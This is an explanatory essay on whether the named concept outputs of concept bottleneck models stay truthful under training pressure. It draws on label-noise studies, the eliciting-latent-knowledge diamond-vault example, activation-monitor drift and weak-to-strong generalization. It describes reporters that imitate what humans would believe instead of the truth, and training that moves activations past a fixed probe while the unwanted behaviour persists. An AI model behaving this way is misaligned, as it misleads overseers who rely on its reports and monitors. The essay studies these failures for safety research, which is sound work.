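# Do named concept outputs stay truthful as optimization pressure increases?

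## What is a named concept output, and what would make it truthful?

A concept output is a number computed by a neural network that its designers intend as the answer to a plain question about the input, such as whether an x-ray shows a bone spur or whether a text gives legal advice. Neural networks compute thousands of intermediate numbers, most of which have no agreed meaning. Designers name some of them in advance so that a person can see what a decision rests on and correct it. That helps only if the number tracks the concept it is named after, and training does not guarantee this in general. This is now a practical concern. In 2026 the company Guide Labs presented a language model with 8 billion parameters that computes its predictions partly from named concepts (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*).

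### The concept bottleneck model

Most research on named concepts uses the concept bottleneck model, an older idea that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) put into its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The network has two parts. A concept head, g, turns the input x (say, the pixels of a knee x-ray) into a short list of numbers, one per concept. A task head, f, computes the final answer y from that list alone. The whole model is f(g(x)).

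Koh and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model by taking an ordinary network, resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, and adding a penalty that trains each unit to match its concept's label. They tested this on 36,369 knee x-rays, where the model predicted a four-level arthritis grade from ten concepts such as bone spurs. They also tested it on 11,788 bird photographs, where it identified 200 species from 112 attributes such as wing color.

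Since the answer depends on the input only through the concept layer, a person can set a concept activation by hand and watch the answer change, which is called an intervention. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error in the arthritis grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Training needs examples with three parts: the input x, a list of concept labels c, and the correct answer y. The task loss penalizes wrong answers, and the concept loss penalizes disagreement with the concept labels. Joint training minimizes a weighted sum of the two over all examples:

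loss = L_task( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

The sum runs over the concepts j, and λ sets how much the concept labels count. As λ goes to zero, the labels stop mattering, and the model becomes an ordinary network with an unusually narrow middle layer. As λ grows without limit, the concept head fits only the labels, and the task head fits the task as well as it can using the concept head's outputs.

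Koh and colleagues compared joint training with independent and sequential training. In independent training, the concept head learns from inputs and concept labels, the task head learns from concept labels and answers, and the two are combined only after training. In sequential training, the concept head learns first and then stays fixed while the task head learns from the concept head's outputs, including its mistakes. In both methods, the task loss does not affect the concept head.

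The choice of training method affects accuracy. On the bird images, Koh and colleagues measured species errors of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for an ordinary network without named concepts. Joint training therefore recovers most of the lost accuracy. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) observe in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* that most work on concept bottleneck models uses joint training.

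Designs also differ in what the task head receives. A concept head for yes-or-no concepts normally produces a probability, such as 0.83 for "bone spur". Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the concept soft if the task head gets that probability, and hard if a threshold turns it into 0 or 1 first. A soft activation preserves uncertainty, which can matter to the answer. For example, a blurred scan at 0.5 may call for a different decision than a clear one at 0.99. A soft activation also allows leakage, where the activation carries information that helps the answer but is not part of the named concept.

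Lockhart and colleagues hold that thresholding a concept output completely prevents it from carrying extra information, but also discards the model's uncertainty about the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) are less sure that thresholding is enough. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, they found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together capture a good deal about the input.

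Some designs pass on a softer value than a probability. In their bird models with sequential and joint training, Koh and colleagues passed on the logit, the unbounded number that a squashing function would turn into a probability. This made interventions awkward because no single logit value means "true" or "false", so they had to pick a value near the top or bottom of the logit's training range. Passing on probabilities made interventions work better, but in joint training it raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

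### A scan reader and the people who label for it

Suppose a hospital builds a concept bottleneck model that uses wrist scans to predict whether a patient needs a cast. Its concept outputs include "fracture present" and "swelling". The task labels come from records of how each patient later fared, while the concept labels come from people who looked at the scans. These labelers recognize every large fracture and never report a fracture that isn't there, but they always miss hairline fractures, so every scan with a hairline fracture is labeled "no fracture". Hairline fractures do leave a faint trace in the pixels, so a network could in principle learn to detect them.

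Real labelers make less regular errors, but similar cases do occur. According to *Interdisciplinary consensus statements on imaging of scaphoid fractures*, readers of ordinary x-rays miss 16% to 19% of fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Doctors then turn to CT or MRI. Some of the missed fractures leave a trace in the x-ray. The two-stage network in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2021) identified 90% of the scaphoid fractures that human observers could not see. That figure is probably at the high end, since *A review of digital orthopedic techniques in pre- and intra-operative management* cites another model that found 41% of such fractures, which was still more than the experts found.

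Koh and colleagues' knee data had similar weaknesses. Two radiologists graded the overall arthritis in each x-ray, and a third settled certain disagreements. But only one radiologist supplied each concept label, except for joint space narrowing. For patients who had never shown definite arthritis in either knee, nobody had assessed most of the concepts, and those concepts were recorded as absent.

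### Four requirements

"Truthful" could mean several things for an output like "fracture present". Four requirements are worth keeping apart, because a concept output can meet some of them and fail others:

1. It is right where the labelers are right.
2. It is right where the labelers are wrong.
3. Its activation carries nothing beyond the named concept.
4. It means the same after further training.

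The scan reader's output should be high on large fractures and low on healthy wrists, which the labelers get right, and also high on hairline fractures, which the labelers miss. A concept head that has learned to output whatever a labeler would say can get every large fracture right and every hairline fracture wrong. The alignment literature calls this a "human simulator".

The ban on extra content applies to the exact value of the activation. If the output is 0.97 for fractures in old patients and 0.93 for fractures in young ones, it is correct both times, yet the task head can recover the patient's age from it. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a human reads. Their example is a variable with the description "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing the variable has exactly the effect on the output that the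 model's own calculation predicts, even though the description is incomplete. A successful intervention therefore shows that the answer depends on the variable, but not that the variable's name is right.

Constancy under further training means that an output keeps its meaning when the model is trained again. Suppose the hospital retrains the scan reader on images from a new machine. If 0.9 used to mean a near-certain fracture and now goes with any dark line across the bone, a doctor who learned to rely on the output is now relying on a detector of dark lines.

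*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list: concepts should be accurate, free of leakage, disentangled from one another, and free of correlations that the true concepts lack. The last three are all requirements that an activation carry nothing extra. But the paper's measures use expert annotations as the truth and assess a model at a single moment, so they don't account for the experts' errors or for drift.

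### What a test score can check

Designers usually judge a concept output by its accuracy on a test set, whose labels usually come from the same labelers as the training labels. This score checks only the first requirement. It counts agreement with a wrong label as a success, so if the labelers missed hairline fractures, a scan reader that detects them scores lower than one that misses them. The score also depends only on which side of the threshold each output falls, so it doesn't measure what else the exact value encodes. Finally, the score applies only to the network as it was when tested.

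Even when the labels are right, the check covers only inputs like those in the test set. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a model can score well on a skewed test set by relying on spurious correlations.

Concept accuracy on the bird benchmark can overstate how well a model describes each photograph. Crowd workers annotated the photographs, and Koh and colleagues used a majority vote within each species to correct mistakes, so if most pictures of a species had the label "black wings", every picture of that species got it. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the voted labels match the original annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% where the annotator was most certain. Yet standard models reach about 95% accuracy on the voted labels.

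A model that relied on what each photograph shows should score about 82%. To reach 95%, it has to output attributes typical of the species whether or not they are visible. A model that recognized the species could score 100% without using the beak or the wings. The original annotations are also noisy, because a single non-expert made each one, so not every disagreement is an error in the voted label. But this noise cannot explain why the models match the voted labels so closely.

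Accuracy on the final answer is even weaker evidence. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies concepts that designers attach to a network after its main training. It reports that networks can reach competitive task accuracy with random, meaningless concepts.

### Where optimization pressure acts

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes on the concept outputs. It takes several forms, which do not all change the same part of the network. In Koh and colleagues' design, the concept head is everything from the pixels to the concept outputs. In larger networks, it is often a thin layer on top of many shared layers, which are also changed by training for other purposes.

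| Pressure | What it changes | What it puts at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More steps or capacity spent on the concept loss | The concept head, toward the labels | Being right where labelers are wrong |
| Task loss with the concept head fixed | The task head only | Nothing new in the activations, though the task head can exploit what is already there |
| Task loss in joint training | The task head and the concept head | Carrying nothing beyond the name |
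| Further training for another purpose | The shared layers below the concept head | Meaning the same as before |
| Loss or reward tied to a concept reading | The layers that produce the reading | The link between the reading and the fact |
| Selection among finished models or answers | No weights, only which candidate survives | Whatever the selection criterion fails to measure |

Training only the task head, the step from concepts to outcome, is the mildest case. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) describes a design for clinical data that shift over time, in which the task head alone can be updated as medical correlations change while the concepts keep their meaning.

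Joint training gives no such protection. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained models on simple pictures of colored shapes and lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, which gives the task more weight in training. Accuracy on the final answer stayed near 100%, but agreement between the concept outputs and the true concepts fell from 98.5% to 51.6%, about what coin flips would give. Koh and colleagues had seen a milder effect on the knee x-rays, where a model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse after they replaced its concept outputs with the true values.

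For the birds, though, Koh and colleagues chose a λ of 0.01, and the average concept error was only about 3%. The same λ can therefore have different effects on different datasets. The difference probably arises because the voted bird labels are the same for every picture of a species, so a network that identifies the species keeps both losses low. The two losses can still conflict on the same birds. When Saralajew and colleagues confined each concept output to image patches 33 pixels wide, adding the task loss cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

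Further training can make a concept output less accurate even if the concept head stays fixed, because the head's inputs change. The best figures come from monitors, which are small classifiers fitted to a finished model's internal activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted monitors for properties such as harmful requests and personal data to two open language models, froze the monitors, and then altered the models. Accuracy fell markedly in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Refitting the monitors recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived in a shifted form. The same mechanism applies to any fixed classifier that reads from changing layers, but the percentages may not carry over to a bottleneck. Duan's monitors played no part in the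 models' answers, whereas a drifting concept output in a bottleneck would also affect the final answer.

Tying a loss or reward to the reading is more direct, because any change that moves the reading in the desired direction then improves the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when the reader stays fixed, training soon moves the activations to the desired side of the reader's threshold while the unwanted behavior persists.

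Selection is easy to overlook because it doesn't change any weights. If the hospital builds ten scan readers and keeps the one whose "fracture present" output best matches the labelers, it favors readers that miss the same hairline fractures the labelers miss, much as more training on the concept loss would.

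## Why can training teach a concept output what labelers would say?

Training compares a concept output with labels, and a label records what somebody judged to be there. If the judgment is wrong, an output that matches it is wrong too. AI safety researchers treat this as part of a larger problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it has inferred about the world, including facts its trainers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

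### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical defenses. Its predictor is a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Most of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. One sequence might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief place a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and steal the real one. Both sequences produce the same footage, so people would give them the same rating.

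But the predictor must somehow represent the screen to predict the footage correctly in the second case. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output head that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on simple scenes where they are confident of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

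Two different reporters do well on the simple scenes. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and converts it into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while a person uses descriptions like "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would search the points for the diamond and output the matching description. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would believe. Once the screen is up, the translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes".

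### How far a concept head resembles a reporter

A concept head also reads a network's internal state and learns from human answers, so it can go wrong in the same way. Imitation is easier for a concept head, though, because it answers a fixed list of questions, while a reporter has to answer any question in ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues considered reporters that answer a single fixed question. They hoped this restriction would favor translation, since the translator would need to locate only a few concepts while the simulator would still need a whole model of human reasoning. The assumption about the simulator looks too strong for a concept like "fracture present", because a head can imitate the labelers by capturing only how they read wrist scans.

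ELK also assumes that the network has the knowledge to begin with. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's own beliefs. If nothing in the scan reader registers a hairline fracture, an output of "no fracture" is untruthful but honest. If earlier layers do register the fracture and the output is still "no fracture", it is neither truthful nor honest. The second case can arise because the scan reader's task labels come from patients' later records, so in joint training the task loss pushes the shared layers to detect hairline traces that the concept labels ignore.

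### What the concept loss measures

The usual concept loss for a yes-or-no concept is cross-entropy. If the output is p, the loss is −ln p when the label is "yes" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "no". Take a group of inputs that the network cannot tell apart, and let q be the fraction that the labelers mark "yes". The average loss on the group, and its slope, are:

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

L′(p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

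The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest when the output p equals q, the probability of the label given the input. The formula has no term for whether the bone is broken, so that affects the result only through what the labelers wrote.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Let r be the probability that the concept truly applies to an input, and suppose first that labelers flip the right answer at random with probability e, whatever the input. Then:

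q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(r − ½)

As long as e is below 50%, q is above one half exactly when r is. Thresholding the output at one half therefore gives the right answer even though many labels are wrong. The label errors still shift the output's exact value, which matters if the task head receives the soft activation. At e = 20%, for example, a fracture that is certainly present gets 0.8 instead of 1.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit on wrong labels rises with the number of possible answers. With ten classes, a learner can in principle tolerate up to 90% wrong labels, provided the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. In the paper's simulations, accuracy stayed close to the best possible until the error rate neared the limit, and then fell sharply.

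Systematic errors depend on the input, so the correct labels don't cancel them out. In the scan example, the labelers miss every hairline fracture, so q is zero on those scans although r is one. Even if the overall error rate is tiny, the output will be wrong wherever the errors are concentrated. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the label majority can be wrong on some share of inputs, then in the worst case any method that learns from those labels alone will be wrong on at least half of that share. The intuition is that the labels would be exactly the same in a world where the labelers were right.

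### Two hundred hairline fractures

Suppose the hospital trains its scan reader on 10,000 scans. Of these, 1,000 show a fracture, but the labelers miss the 200 fractures that are hairline and mark those scans "no fracture". A truthful head that gives every answer with 99% confidence agrees with 98% of the labels. Its average loss is 0.98 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.02 × (−ln 0.01), or about 0.102. Nine tenths of that comes from the 200 scans the labelers got wrong. A head that copies the labelers with the same confidence has a loss of about 0.010.

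A third head might be too limited to tell hairline fractures from large ones. It would have to give all 1,000 fractures the same output, and the best value would be 0.8, because the labelers marked 800 of them.

| Head | Output on large fractures | Output on hairline fractures | Agreement with labels | Actually correct | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | 0.99 | 0.99 | 98% | 100% | 0.102 |
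| Limited | 0.80 | 0.80 | 98% | 100% | 0.059 |
| Labeler-copying | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100% | 98% | 0.010 |

(All three heads output 0.01 on healthy wrists.)

The limited head is right about every scan because it lacks the capacity to learn the labelers' blind spot. A head with more capacity can separate the 200 hairline scans from the rest and lower its output on them to near zero, which cuts the loss from 0.059 to 0.010 but makes it miss one fracture in five. More data also makes the blind spot easier to learn. A sample of 100 scans would contain about two hairline fractures, too few to distinguish a blind spot from a couple of mistakes, but 200 cases make the pattern clear.

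Longer training also widens the gap, since it tends to make outputs more confident. At 99.9% confidence, the copying head's loss falls to 0.001 while the truthful head's rises to 0.139. If the truthful head uses one level of confidence for all its answers, its loss can't go below about 0.098, whereas the copying head's can approach zero.

Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* makes the same comparison for models that answer questions in words. His "intended policy" answers honestly, while his "instrumental policy" answers in whatever way gives a low loss. If the training answers contain predictable errors, the instrumental policy has the lower loss. Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim. They show that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent simulates the evaluator. An agent is robustly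 capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective under every change in the data. No real network meets that standard, so the theorem describes the limit that stronger optimization approaches.

Christiano and colleagues suggest reducing the errors by penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, training a second AI to point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most affect the reporter's behavior. They think that if training a truthful reporter takes only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is clearly tolerable. The hospital's rate, 1 in 50, is far higher. Leaving out the scans that labelers are unsure about would not help much either, because the labelers confidently mistake wrists with hairline fractures for healthy ones.

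### When every label is correct

If the hospital removes all 200 hairline scans from the training set, the remaining labels are all correct, and the truthful head and the copying head give identical outputs on the remaining scans. Both heads have the same loss, so training on this data doesn't favor either one. Which one training produces depends on factors such as the network's initial weights, any penalties in the training objective, and the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Their outputs differ only after deployment, when a patient with a hairline fracture is scanned.

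Friedl and colleagues also prove a result for labels that contain no errors. In their example, a model is trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training snippets but would miss subtler bugs. If the training method favors none of the models that do equally well in training over the others, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code is correct. This theorem is weaker than the one for flawed labels because it shows only that training may produce such a model, without giving a probability. Actual training methods also favor some solutions over others, and the theorem doesn't establish which ones.

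Better labels can break the tie. If the hospital labels its hairline scans from MRI, the copying head gets those scans wrong and its loss goes up. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues similarly propose letting a person operate it and try to fool the people watching, then labeling the scene from what the operator knows. But they point out that a reporter could instead learn to imitate a better-informed person, and would still fail on tampering that no person could think of. This hardly matters for wrist fractures, because MRI finds most of what a doctor needs to know, but it matters more for concepts where no better instrument exists.

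### Penalties on the simulator

If simulators and translators fit the labels equally well, the training objective could include a penalty that falls more heavily on simulators. Christiano and colleagues examined several such penalties in theory, using a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a situation where it produces a simulator. A single plausible situation, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat the method.

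A penalty on complexity could favor the translator over the simulator when the predictor is simple, because the翻translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But the human model has a fixed size, and the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more elaborate, so the penalty can end up favoring the simulator. *ELK Proposal* says that translation probably also takes more computation as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while simulation takes a fixed amount.

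Christiano and colleagues work out an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. Their imagined humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator uses the rules humans use to describe the objects' behavior, which grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator.

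Another candidate is to penalize computation time. Inferring from footage what a person would conclude can be slow, whereas a translator can reuse the predictor's work. The counterexample is a very large predictor with easy training scenes, where the translator may have to consult a huge number of internal variables while the human reasoning takes a fixed, modest amount of time. Harder scenes would help only if they slowed the simulator more than the translator, and some, such as those that depend on an encrypted message, would be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones because a well-chosen dataset might still make translation faster than simulation.

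"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for relying on "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. A simulator depends on the predicted footage, which comes last. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips much later. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator also needs the later prediction of whether the rip will show on camera. The counterexample is a thief who disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. When he tampers with the camera, it is already settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. A reporter that stops as soon as either "the diamond is safe" or "people will believe it is safe" is settled can therefore answer earlier than the translator, but it answers wrongly.

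This last penalty would probably backfire on a concept head. In the vault, people judge by the footage, which the predictor computes last, but in the hospital, labelers judge by the scan, which is the network's input. Penalizing late variables would therefore push the head toward early layers, close to the evidence the labelers used.

Other penalties exploit a translator's dependence on one particular predictor. Rearranging the predictor's internal variables breaks a translator but not a simulator, which needs only the footage. Training could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by spot-checking a few variables and giving nonsense answers if they look unfamiliar. Training could also compare answers across similar scenes and penalize a reporter that describes tampering only where it is visible, but the reporter might then learn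 to give answers that pass whatever checks people can apply.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original work, then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample for each main family of proposals. Some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage. Others proposed requiring that small changes in the predictor's state produce small changes in the answers. That fails if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect. Another family would reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI.

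These counterexamples are possible, but nobody has shown that ordinary networks end up in them. Christiano put the chance that a solution to the worst case exists at about 50%. For practical use, he and his colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as suspicious if any of them reports tampering. A hospital could do the same with several fracture heads and send a scan to a doctor if any of them gives a high score. This works best when the labels are correct and the heads generalize from them differently. If all the heads learn from labels that miss hairline fractures, they are likely to miss them in the same scans.

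### What the name refers to

Training adjusts a function from activations to outputs until the outputs fit the labels. The name "fracture present" plays no part in this calculation, so what the output detects depends only on the function. Many functions can fit the labels equally well. If the fractured wrists in the training set were exactly the swollen ones, a head that detects swelling would have the same loss as a head that detects fractures. Adding swollen wrists without fractures to the training set would rule out this particular confusion.

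Even varied training data cannot rule out a head that predicts what labelers would say. A flexible enough head can match any set of labels using some combination of activations, whether or not the network uses that combination to represent fractures. The network also has no way to correct a head that misreads its activations, as a speaker could correct an interpreter.

*ARC's first technical report* describes ELK's core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues add that looking inside the network doesn't remove this difficulty. If a single neuron tracks the diamond, a researcher can find it and check how it relates to other neurons. But when the concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, the search can construct the pattern the researcher hoped to find. The researcher needs evidence beyond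 the labels to choose between interpretations, such as whether the supposed fracture signal fits with the network's other calculations.

### Why the truth may be easier to learn

Many machine learning researchers are more optimistic. Christiano reports that a large share of the optimists he has talked to expect sufficiently capable models to generalize in the intended way. They reason that a capable model already needs an accurate picture of the world to do its main job, so reading an answer off that picture may be simpler than building a separate model of what a labeler would say.

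There is some evidence that networks contain information about what is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that this ability improves with scale. It also cites work that found, without truth labels, directions in a model's activations that track whether statements are true. It concludes that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it.

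Zhu and colleagues took image networks that had already learned general visual features, kept those features fixed, and trained only a linear classifier on top, using labels with real human errors. In one version of a ten-class photo dataset, 40% of the labels were wrong, yet the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy on the true classes. A network that they trained in full on noisy labels overfitted, and its accuracy fell as the errors increased. This suggests that a small concept head on top of fixed, well-trained layers is safer than one whose training can change all the layers below it.

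But the photo labels were a favorable case. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label was wrong for no more than about 4% of the images, so the errors were mostly scattered ones that correct labels outnumber. Hairline fractures are different, because the labelers always miss them. Even a linear head could copy that error if the layers below contain one feature for "fracture" and another for how visible the break is, since it would only need to give weight to both.

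The optimists' argument is therefore strongest when the labels are correct and the network already represents the concept. The scan reader already represents fractures only if its lower layers have learned to group hairline fractures with large ones. In that case the truthful rule is shorter, because copying the labelers requires an exception for hairline fractures. If the layers learn from the concept labels alone, copying the labelers is simpler, because detecting large fractures is enough to match them and learning to detect fainter traces wouldn't improve the match. Networks that learn from human writing are harder to judge, because they learn both about the world and, in detail, what people say about it. Christiano points out that a model that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to imitate their answers, so the simulator may also require little extra machinery in such a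 network.

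## Do models trained on flawed labels copy the flaws?

The formula for the concept loss predicts that a concept head will average out random label errors and copy systematic ones. Most experimental results match this prediction. But random errors do more damage in small datasets than the formula suggests, and large language models repeat fewer of their supervisors' systematic errors than one might expect.

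### Random errors in concept labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, added artificial errors to the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues had used. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability. At 40% noise, accuracy at naming the species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. Concept alignment, which measures how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts, fell from 84.3% to 58.4%. Corrupting only the concept labels did almost as much damage as corrupting both the concept and species labels.

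The flawed labels hurt the concept outputs much less than the final answers. The head was trained on labels that were right only 60% of the time, yet its outputs matched the clean labels 85.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% after training on clean labels. It therefore averaged out many of the errors. However, a head that always answered "no" would score about 80%, because only about 20% of the clean labels are "yes".

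Nearly all the damage was also concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. Accuracy on those was 39.6%, while accuracy on the rest stayed at 98.6%. Park and colleagues suspect that noise makes rare concepts especially hard to learn, and simple arithmetic supports this. If a concept applies to 5% of photographs, flipping 40% of the labels leaves 3% of photographs with a correct "yes" and gives another 38% a false one. Within any one species, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones, but only by 60 to 40 on average. With about 30 training photographs per species, wrong labels would outnumber correct ones by chance roughly one time in ten.

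Part of the collapse in species accuracy came from the task head. The main experiments used independent training, so the task head learned from the corrupted concept labels too. When Park and colleagues replaced every concept output with its true value, the model trained at 40% noise still classified only 53.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels.

With joint training, the noise mostly lowered concept accuracy. On the bird dataset, concept accuracy at 40% noise was 57.3%, lower than the accuracy of the training labels. On a dataset of animal photographs, accuracy at naming the animal fell from 88.8% to 81.7%, while concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%.

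Park and colleagues also tried less uniform errors. In one version, an error in one concept's label led to an error in the next concept's label, and in another, errors were random within groups of related concepts, such as wing colors. The results were similar, with slightly larger losses in concept accuracy at high noise. But both patterns link errors to each other across concepts rather than to a recognizable kind of photograph, so they don't test what happens when labelers always miss the same thing.

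### Concept labels from other models

Expert labels are expensive, so many designers now get concept labels from vision-language models, networks trained on images and text. These models' errors are likely to be systematic. A model that mistakes one kind of image for another will tend to do so every time, and a concept head trained on its labels can learn that pattern.

Debole and colleagues compared three such annotators with expert labels. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase, Grounding DINO locates the objects a phrase describes, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. The researchers measured precision, the share of reported concepts that are present, and recall, the share of present concepts that the annotator reports. LLaVA reached 92% precision and 66% recall on the birds, 69% and 67% on celebrity faces, and only 13% on both measures for computer-drawn shapes. The concepts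 in the drawings are simple colors and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect the scores were low because the drawings differ too much from the images the annotators learned from.

A follow-up paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), reports the AUROC of concept outputs that learned from CLIP and Grounding DINO. AUROC is the probability that an output ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

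| Images | Annotator | Precision | Recall | Concept AUROC, annotator's labels | Concept AUROC, expert labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Drawn shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
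| Drawn shapes | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The heads seem to reproduce the disagreement. Concept outputs were good on the birds and poor everywhere else, and so were the labels. The models also differ in architecture, so not all of the gap is due to the labels. The expert labels for the birds are only the species-level votes.

Poor concept predictions did not always hurt the final answer. On the drawn shapes, the model that learned from CLIP scored 0.96 out of 1 at detecting a red pill, although its concept AUROC was 0.72.

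Park and colleagues found something similar when they had ChatGPT label which concepts apply to each bird species. Its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. (This probably measures overlap between the concepts marked "yes", because answering "no" to everything would match about 80% of individual labels.) Yet a model trained on ChatGPT's labels still classified 68.5% of the birds correctly, a loss of 5.8 percentage points. Random errors in only 10% of the labels had lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. ChatGPT's errors probably did less harm because it gave every photograph of a species the same labels. A consistent label helps to identify the species even if it is false, so systematic errors can make the concept outputs untruthful with little loss of accuracy in identifying species.

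### Strong models with weak supervisors

Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can use a small model as the flawed labeler and keep the correct answers for themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on a task, used their predictions to label new examples, and fine-tuned larger pretrained models on those labels. The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and a fully informed student the larger model recovered:

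gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0.

Models trained on a weaker model's labels usually outperform that weaker model. In the best-known result, which OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization* summarizes, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. The training used an extra loss term that rewards confident predictions, including ones that contradict the weaker model.

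Without that term, the students copied some errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the actual students often agreed noticeably more. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data are limited.

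When the student was much larger than the supervisor, longer training often raised its true accuracy at first and then lowered it before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which the supervisor cannot provide. More data can also hurt the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of models trained on other models' outputs, in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually erased the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable.

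Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while holding the number of errors fixed. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy was the same, and the student did much better than its labels. In a third, they added random flips to the first supervisor's labels. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy returned to about that of the supervisor without the flips.

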